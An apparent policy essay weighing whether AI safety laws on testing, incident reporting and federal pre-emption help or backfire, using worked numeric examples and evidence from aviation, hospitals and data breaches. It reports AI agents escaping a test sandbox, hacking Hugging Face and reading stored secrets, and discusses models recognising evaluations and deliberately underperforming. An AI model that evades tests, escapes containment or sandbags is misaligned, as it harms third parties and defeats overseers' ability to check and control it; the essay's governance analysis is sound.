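A perfectly contained test can still reduce safety if people trust a passing result too much. Suppose companies want to release 1,000 models, and 100 of them are dangerous. A mandatory test catches 60% of the dangerous models and never fails a safe one, and the regulator blocks the models it catches. If each dangerous model would do one unit of harm, the law reduces total harm from 100 units to 40.

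Now suppose that customers see the passes and loosen their own safeguards, so that each remaining dangerous model does three times as much harm. The total is then 120 units, a fifth more than without the law. The break-even multiple is 2.5, because 40 × 2.5 = 100. If a test catches a share c of the dangerous models, the law backfires when looser safeguards multiply the harm by more than:

1 / (1 − c)

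The proportion of models that are dangerous makes no difference to this result, but the quality of the test makes a large one.

| Dangerous models caught | Harm if nobody relaxes | Harm if looser safeguards triple it | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no test) | 100 | – | – |
| 20% | 80 | 240 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 60 | 180 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 40 | 120 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 60 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | 10 |

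If a precaution was preventing two-thirds of the harm, dropping it triples the harm that occurs. The law in this example increases harm if the abandoned precaution would have prevented a larger share of it than the test does. A hospital whose doctors catch 90% of an AI model's errors should not stop checking because the model has passed a test that catches 60% of bad models.

The example assumes that every customer relaxes. If only half do, average harm doubles instead of tripling, and the total is 80 units, so the law still helps. It breaks even when three-quarters relax. Some relaxation is also reasonable. Of the 940 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 4%, though it is a mistake to treat that as zero.

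No one knows what share of problems AI evaluations catch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how far decision-makers can rely on capability assessments. Evaluations have clearly missed at least one problem. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not warn it of behaviour as bad as the incidents revealed. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

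### Models that recognize tests

A test catches less if the model can recognize it as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 records, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked them to identify the evaluations. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

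This measures whether models can recognize tests when asked to, not whether they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. Other research suggests that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to this awareness changed a model's safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, warns that safety scores can become "optimistic upper bounds".

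Awareness of being tested can make a model look either safer or less safe. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Something like the second effect may have contributed to Anthropic's incidents. A model may also deliberately underperform on capability tests. A regulator can't assume that every score is too favourable and add a fixed margin.

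Evaluators can decline to give assurance when they have no basis for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A law that accepted only a pass or a fail by a set date would discourage evaluators from declining. A law that instead blocked release until evaluators reached a conclusion would encourage companies to build models that evaluators could test.

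### What happened with website certificates

The closest documented case of misleading safety certificates comes from websites in the 2000s, many of which displayed seals from private organizations that vouched for their privacy practices. The US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed such schemes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked the sites that held seals against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested websites for junk mail, spyware and other problems.

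In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reports that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. In a sample of over 500,000 leading websites, 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure. He attributes this to adverse selection. A dishonest site gains more from a seal than a site that people already trust does, so dishonest sites are especially likely to apply if the standard is easy to meet. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly safer than sites without one.

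According to Edelman, a certificate is useful only if trustworthy sites receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. The hypothetical AI test meets this condition, since all the safe models pass and only 40% of the dangerous ones do. But a pass could become a bad sign if dangerous models were better at recognizing tests. If 95% of dangerous models passed and only 90% of safe ones did, a model that passed would be slightly more likely to be dangerous than one chosen at random.

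TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, they don't refute his finding, because a site can improve its privacy policy and still send its users junk mail. Edelman's measure wasn't neutral either, since SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules exactly and he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.

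The kind of adverse selection that Edelman found should not arise with mandatory AI tests, because it depended on websites choosing whether to apply for a seal. His comparison of sites also doesn't show how many visitors dropped their precautions because of a seal. His explanation of why the standards stayed low applies better to AI. The certifiers depended on fees from the companies they certified, and since January 2003 TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints without requiring any member to change anything.

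AI evaluators can also depend on the companies they judge for access, if not for fees. When researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Readers had to take their word for it, and a company with a worse report might have used its veto. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much wider access and let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic chose these terms, but a law that requires outside evaluation could make them compulsory.

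### Findings that nobody acts on

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue, Axios reports. When OpenAI dealt with a related security problem in early July, the leaders in charge didn't know how significant the first team's discovery was, and the company restarted the tests. The Stack, a technology news site, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also been warned that how it trained its models could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

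OpenAI had the evidence but no reliable way to get it to someone who would stop the test. It has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A legal duty to evaluate would not have created such a rule. A duty to tell the authorities would not have created one either, since they become involved only after they hear of a problem.

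The earlier calculation assumed that the regulator blocks every model that fails. If it blocks only half of them, and the others do as much harm as before, the law backfires if looser safeguards multiply the harm from models that pass by more than 1.75, instead of 2.5. If it blocks none, any loosening of safeguards makes people less safe. Customers could reduce the harm by avoiding models that failed, but only if they knew the results.

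People may also disagree about what a result means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a law requires only an evaluation, the company decides whether the threshold is met and what to do if it is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers set thresholds before deployment and keep the ability to reduce a model's functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down.

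### A dangerous model that someone can steal

Blocking a dangerous model's release still leaves a file of its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's filters. Test results may even show thieves which model is worth stealing.

Suppose a model would do 10 units of harm a year if its developer released it with filters, and 100 units if a criminal group stole it. With a 5% chance of theft, the expected harm is 15 units if the model is released and 5 if a mandatory test leads to its release being blocked. The test has helped, although weak security has reduced its value. But if the published finding attracts more thieves and raises the chance of theft above 15%, the country would have been safer without the test. This could happen, but none of the incidents in 2026 shows thieves choosing a target from its test results,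 and skilled thieves could probably guess which companies have the most capable models anyway.

Testing can weaken security more directly. According to Axios, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also entered OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A model that escapes its test may therefore damage defences that also keep thieves out. A law that required developers to give outside testers copies of the weights would also create more places to steal them from.

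Anthropic began strengthening its security in April 2026, partly because it judged that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But Anthropic writes that "what this work missed was evaluations", above all those run by third parties. The July incidents happened in an environment that another company had built, so Anthropic's internal security was not at fault. A law could make the same mistake if it set security standards for developers' own premises but left out their testing partners.

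OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a finding can lead to restrictions short of a ban. On 1 September 2026, the company named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI had already decided to monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models whenever they use tools, including in ordinary internal work.

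Here OpenAI used the evaluation to decide which capabilities to restrict, and used access controls to restrict them while letting customers use the rest of the model. Neither would have protected the public as well alone. But OpenAI chose these limits itself, and a law that required it only to evaluate Astra would have let it offer the full capabilities to everyone. The limits also apply only to people who use the model through OpenAI. Someone who stole the weights could bypass them, so their effectiveness depends on how well the weights are secured.

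## Incident reporting without legal protection, liability or follow-up

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had warnings that never reached anyone who would stop the tests. Incident reporting laws address a wider version of this problem by requiring companies to tell an outside authority when something goes wrong. An incident report makes people safer only if the steps before and after it also work.

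1. Someone detects the incident.
2. The company reports it to somebody who can use the information.
3. An expert works out the cause.
4. The company, and any others with the same fault, correct it.

Suppose companies detect half of all incidents and report 20% of those. An agency finds the cause in half the reports, and half of its findings lead other companies to fix something. Then only 2.5% of incidents lead to a fix elsewhere. A law that raises the reporting rate to 80% would increase this to 10%. But if the agency has nobody to analyse the reports, no incidents lead to a fix elsewhere, whatever the reporting rate. The benefit of a law that covers only reporting therefore depends on whether companies detect incidents, the agency finds their causes, and other companies act on the findings.

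A company can fix its own faults without telling anyone, so a report is useful mainly because others can learn from it, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's disclosure.

Correction can fail even when detection is fast. California's complaint against OpenAI describes an agent that escaped from a training run on 20 September 2026 and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing automatically stopped the run, which continued for another two hours.

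### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident
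- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The version of New York's RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four categories but sets a shorter deadline. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

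| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
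| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who manage the most serious risks | No section of its own | EU whistleblower directive |

Both American laws also give a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

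The American definitions leave out some alarming events. Under SB 53, a developer whose frontier model weights are stolen has no duty to report the theft until it leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage. By then the thief might have had the model for months. The European code is broader and requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

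California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that does not look for incidents may never have to report one. SB 53 requires large developers to cover how they identify incidents in a safety framework, but each company writes its own framework. New York makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished, because its 72-hour deadline can start as soon as the company has reason to believe an incident has happened.

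California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they can fine only large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In both states, only the attorney general can seek the fine. New York's law also does not let private citizens sue over a violation, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk.

Employees can help bring unreported incidents to light. SB 53 protects those who warn the authorities about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that this excludes contractors, outside auditors and most other staff. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation,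 but it is less help to an engineer who has seen something dangerous that is legal.

Finally, neither state requires much analysis. A report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, include a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and note whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to identify a cause or a remedy. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and may pass them to other agencies. From 2027 it must also publish a yearly summary that groups the incidents together and omits names. Legislators may be able to use this summary to see how often incidents occur, but it will rarely have enough detail for another developer to work out which software fault to fix.

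### The first year in California

California had published no results from SB 53 by late 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and the public can file confidential reports, but does not say how many have been filed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies have reported no incidents, reported a few or broken the law.

The Hugging Face breach showed the limits of the definition. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach because it killed or injured nobody and did not cause catastrophic harm. The article also cites an exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion covers only the fourth category, deception, and only when the test was designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so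 a lawyer could argue that the fourth category applied if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove, and OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the law did not apply.

OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, a few days after Hugging Face had announced that someone had attacked it. In another case, OpenAI's AI gained access in June 2026 to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least 72 days later. Until then, the government did not know about the problem and so could not check its own records for it.

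A legal deadline would normally start when the company discovered the access, so the 72 days do not measure how long OpenAI stayed silent. They also do not show that companies ignore a weak rule. Access to a website is reportable under SB 53 only if it meets one of the four definitions, and even then the report goes to an office in California. SB 53 does not require companies to tell the organization whose system a model has entered, which would have been the most useful report for Medicare or Hugging Face.

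According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told state investigators of more than 80. If so, the public had heard of about a third of them at most. The allegations have not yet been tested in court, and the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks.

The state's main claims in the lawsuit are public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These older, broader laws let the attorney general challenge how OpenAI ran its tests, whereas SB 53's reporting duty covers only whether a company told the state about certain incidents. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000. The court order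 he wants, requiring OpenAI to change its practices, therefore probably matters more than the penalties.

OpenAI replied that it had been transparent, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI company had identified. Whether or not OpenAI is right, other companies may conclude that being candid about incidents will hurt them. They could also conclude that denial would hurt them more, since Hugging Face's announcement had already made the attack public and OpenAI might have fared worse if it had denied its part.

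California may soon require more. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for proposals to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The resulting report recommends a 48-hour deadline, broader reporting, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposals would also let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. After each shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would add analysis and correction to incident reporting, but only for the most serious cases. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

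### Why a company might keep quiet

Suppose an AI model harms some of a company's customers, but nobody outside the company knows the model was responsible. If the company reports the incident, the customers will sue and win $5 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, in which case the company pays the same $5 million plus the maximum fine of $1 million.

- Cost of reporting: $5 million
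- Expected cost of silence: 20% × ($5 million + $1 million) = $1.2 million

Breaking the law saves the company $3.8 million on average. In general, if L is the liability, F the fine and p the chance of discovery, reporting is cheaper only when

F > L × (1 − p) / p

If the chance of discovery is 20%, reporting is cheaper only if the fine is more than $20 million, four times the liability. With a $1 million fine, the chance of discovery must be above 83%, and with New York's $3 million fine for later violations, it must be above 62.5%. Under the European maximum, a company with turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million, which would make reporting cheaper even if the chance of discovery were only 1%.

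If whistleblower protection raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 50%, a fine of just over $5 million would be enough.

The example assumes that the company cares only about money and that a cover-up costs it nothing beyond the fine, but a real cover-up can cost far more. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had already hit, and dragged her along the road. Regulators accused Cruise of leaving out details. Teslarati's *California regulators add new reporting requirements for self-driving cars* reports a state penalty of $112,500, the maximum, for late reporting and a federal penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete disclosure. California also suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, which hurt the company much more. AI developers need no such permit to train or release a model, so California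 cannot threaten to suspend one.

Cybersecurity offers some evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that most organizations kept attacks secret when the law allowed it, because they feared reputational damage, lawsuits and attention from regulators. Insurers therefore lacked the data to work out how often attacks happened or which precautions prevented them. Liability also weakened the analysis of attacks that led to insurance claims, because the lawyers overseeing an investigation sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff used it.

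Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that California was wise to begin with reporting and leave liability for later. But their account is a history of the insurance market and does not measure how many more attacks companies would have reported without the threat of lawsuits. They also say SB 53 limits the penalty for major incidents to $1 million, but that limit applies only to the fine for breaking the Act's own rules. SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies unchanged, so victims can still sue for the full harm if another law allows it.

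### Protecting the report but not the conduct

A legislature could encourage reporting by giving immunity to any company that reports an incident. But a company that expected immunity would have less reason to prevent incidents. A narrower rule would stop victims from using the report in court but still let them sue if they could prove what happened from other evidence, such as computer records or witnesses.

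Suppose this rule reduces a reporting company's expected liability from $5 million to $1 million, because some victims never find enough evidence of their own. A company that hides the incident gets no protection.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice | Expected payment to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $5 million | $1.2 million | Silence | $1 million |
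| Victims cannot use the report | $1 million | $1.2 million | Reporting | $1 million |
| Immunity for companies that report | $0 | $1.2 million | Reporting | $0 |

With these numbers, protecting the report costs victims nothing on average, because without protection the company would have hidden the incident four times out of five. The authorities also get a report they would not otherwise have had. Immunity produces the same report, but the company pays nothing for the harm. The result depends on how much evidence victims can find without the report. If they could find almost none, protecting the report would have much the same effect as immunity.

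The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 US law, takes the narrower approach. It keeps the reports it requires out of court but does not protect the underlying records that a company would have kept anyway.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act protect reports only from public records requests, so a journalist cannot demand a copy from the state. SB 53 does not stop a plaintiff from obtaining the company's own copy during a lawsuit or using it as evidence. New York's office must also consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue the company. The states have good reasons for these rules, since a report might reveal a serious violation, but a company's lawyers will probably review each report as potential evidence before anyone sends it.

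### Evidence from aviation

Airlines have long experience of separating incident reports from punishment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 but worried that pilots would not confide in the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 it handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and warns about hazards.

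The FAA may not use these reports to punish a pilot unless they concern an accident or a crime. It can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it waives the penalty if the pilot acted inadvertently, filed a report within 10 days and meets certain other conditions.

In 2001, Denmark changed its law to require air traffic controllers to report incidents, with possible punishment if they did not. In return, the law kept reports confidential and protected controllers from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of gross negligence or substance abuse. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control*, recorded a rise from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year.

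Such a large and sudden rise is unlikely to reflect more dangerous flying. It suggests that controllers had not been reporting most incidents. But the law introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. More reports give investigators more to learn from, but the Danish comparison does not show that flying became safer, because it counts reports rather than accidents.

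AI incident counts require the same caution. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more attention from people who submit cases.

Aviation may also make protected reporting look more effective than it would be in AI. A pilot who reports a mistake fears losing her licence and her job, and a promise not to punish her removes most of that fear. An AI company that reports an incident risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and a similar promise may remove less of that risk. The company also decides how much to spend on preventing the next incident, so excusing it could do more damage than excusing a pilot.

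### Evidence from hospitals

A disclosure rule can do measurable harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see signs of risk that the adjustment didn't include. Surgeons could therefore improve their published rates by operating on healthier patients.

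Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used records of elderly American Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They studied everyone admitted with a heart attack, a group surgeons do not select, as well as patients who had bypass surgery. Looking only at surgical patients could have made the reports seem successful simply because surgeons had turned away the sickest.

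After the states began publishing the scores, surgeons operated on healthier patients. More patients had surgery overall, and patients were better matched to hospitals, but sicker patients had worse health outcomes and hospitals spent more. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

Hannan and colleagues (1994) had reached a much more favourable result, finding that New York's death rate from bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But they studied only patients who had the surgery and did not compare New York with other states, so some of the fall could be due to which patients surgeons chose to operate on.

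For AI, the closest parallel is published test results, not confidential incident reports. A company that knew customers would compare its scores might avoid tests it expected to fail, or classify borderline incidents as minor. It would have little reason to do this if the state kept its report secret and merged it into a yearly total. The hospital study does show that better information can lead to worse results if those being measured can change what gets measured.

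### Evidence from data breaches

Data-breach laws are closer to a bare duty to disclose. They require organizations to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information. California's took effect in 2003, and most other states later passed their own at different times.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used these differences in timing to compare identity theft complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without such a law. After accounting for lasting differences between states and for national trends, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

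The benefit is modest, and the estimate is based on complaints, which many victims never make. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no significant effect. Still, the best estimate is that a duty to disclose helped, even though it did not directly require better security.

One likely reason is that the laws got the information to people who could use it. Someone who learns that a thief has her details can watch her bank account or freeze her credit. Companies may also have improved their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters. Schwarcz and Wolff add that breach reports gave insurers enough data to start covering breaches, while other kinds of attack remained hard to insure. Under SB 53, reports go to a state office and are kept secret, so victims get nothing to act on and companies risk less damage to their reputations.

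### Little effect or real harm

The AI evidence so far suggests that SB 53's reporting rule was weak and achieved little. The law probably did not require a report on the most prominent AI incident of its first year, but that incident would not have been reportable without SB 53 either, so the gap in the law did not make the incident worse.

A reporting law could reduce safety by discouraging companies from looking for faults. Suppose a company investigates 80 of every 100 near misses and fixes the fault behind each one. A new law requires it to report every finding, and its lawyers, fearing lawsuits, persuade it to investigate only 50. The law leaves 30 faults in place that the company would have fixed. If the 50 reports led other companies to fix fewer than 30 equally serious faults, people would be less safe than without the law.

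Nobody has shown that an AI reporting law has had this effect. The lawyers Schwarcz and Wolff describe were responding to the threat of lawsuits, which existed whether or not the law required a report. SB 53 also gives companies little reason to stop investigating near misses, because its high reporting threshold exempts nearly all of them.

A reporting law might also create false assurance if people assumed that the state knew about every serious incident. Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that it could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. In 2026, however, the reporting law's failure to cover the Hugging Face attack became news within days and led to demands for a stronger law, which suggests that the public had not stopped worrying.

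California's plan to cover more incidents would make SB 53 more useful, but making near misses reportable would also increase the risk that the law backfires. The recommendations CalMatters lists would make incidents harder to hide by protecting more whistleblowers and giving independent auditors a larger role, but they include no protection for the report itself. A company that investigated a near miss would therefore still be writing evidence that a plaintiff could use against it.

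## Laws that give up one safeguard to gain another

The losses described so far come from how companies, rivals or testers respond to a rule, but a law can also remove a safeguard by its own terms. Congress might require audits of AI companies and, in the same act, cancel state laws that already bind them (pre-emption). A state might certify a model and then protect its developer from lawsuits (a safe harbour). Such a law may still add more protection than it removes.

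In 2025 Congress considered a budget bill clause that would have barred states and cities from regulating AI for ten years, while putting almost nothing in place of their rules. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the pressure to centralize power over AI continued after the vote. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal bills of 2026 would also override state laws, but they offer much more in return.

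### The main laws and bills

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds outside audits to the kind of safety frameworks and incident reports that California and New York require.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They then split it up, and its rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Anthropic then wrote its own draft, the AEGIS Act, and gave it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained a copy in October.

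| Law or bill | Main duties and powers | Gaps | What it overrides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, reports of the worst incidents | No compulsory outside audits | City and county rules on the same risks | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar, with faster incident reports and a state office that can make some rules | No whistleblower section | No other state's law | Starts in January 2027 |
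| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar, plus outside audits | No licensing of auditors, whom developers pay | No other state's law | Enacted in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Federal version of the state duties, with licensed auditors | No clear power to act on a bad audit | State laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Discussion draft, since split up |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Frameworks, incident reports, annual audits, licensed evaluators for the largest developers, emergency orders | No whistleblower section | State duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports, and other federal powers to stop a model over an imminent catastrophe | In a House committee, with Trahan rewriting it |
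| AEGIS Act | Tests, safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection | No licensing of evaluators, and almost no power to write further rules | State rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, and other agencies' power to halt a model | Private draft that Anthropic plans to revise |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than California's law in several ways. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody had been hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would have been much more likely to require a report. Developers could also be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued.

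FRONTIER gives large developers at least a year to publish their first safety frameworks. If the state laws stopped applying as soon as the bill became law, developers would have neither a state nor a federal duty in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by making each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement begins.

FRONTIER would also replace one federal power with another. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. In a July article, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called this power improvised and legally doubtful. FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A longer suspension would require a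 full written finding. In return, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by any other means.

That exclusivity could affect the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models on government orders. Under FRONTIER, another law can authorize a restriction over an imminent catastrophe only if it expressly refers to FRONTIER's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills without such a reference, companies would have to be able to shut down their models, but officials might have to follow FRONTIER's procedure before ordering a shutdown.

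### Comparing a federal bill with the laws it would replace

Judging a federal bill now means comparing it with a baseline that includes state laws, which is harder than asking whether a federal audit is better than no audit.

1. Match each state duty with its federal replacement, including definitions, deadlines and penalties.
2. Find out who would enforce the new duty, and whether they have the staff and the will.
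3. Add any state laws on other subjects that the override would cancel.
4. Estimate what the states would have passed while the override lasted.
5. Check whether the bill removes powers that courts or federal agencies already have.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, applies most of these steps to the Great American AI Act. He prefers its duties to the state versions, even where the wording is nearly identical, because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Under the federal draft, the department could set a minimum quality for such documents and license auditors. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing as little trouble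 as possible.

He has doubts about the second step, since the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety. But he thinks it would still help to have the legal structure ready for officials who took the danger more seriously.

Bullock nevertheless judged the draft "net-negative" as written because of how it overrides state laws. He thinks cancelling the three state laws on catastrophic risk in exchange for stronger federal versions, which he calls one-to-one pre-emption, would be a very reasonable compromise. But the draft would cancel any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, and he expects courts to consider what a law does as well as how it is worded. The Supreme Court did this when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from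 doing.

The draft would therefore almost certainly invalidate a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also invalidate some states' rules on chatbots used by children, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. The draft had no child safety rules to replace these laws. A bill like this could reduce the risk of catastrophe while increasing other harms, so anyone measuring overall safety has to count both.

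Bullock is most concerned about laws that states have not yet passed. Suppose existing state laws prevent $10 million of harm a year and a new federal law would prevent $25 million. The federal law is clearly better on the day it passes, but suppose the states would have strengthened their laws over the next two years.

| | Harm prevented in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
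| State laws stay as they are | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| States strengthen their laws | $10 million | $25 million | $50 million | $85 million |
| Federal law that blocks state laws | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million | $75 million |
| Federal law that lets stronger state laws stand | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million | $100 million |

If the states were certain to strengthen their laws, the blocking law would leave people worse off by $10 million over the three years. If the chance were only 50%, state laws would prevent $57.5 million in harm on average, and the blocking law would be better. With these invented figures, the blocking law does harm only if the chance is above about 82%. So a critic who relies on future state laws needs some evidence that they would pass.

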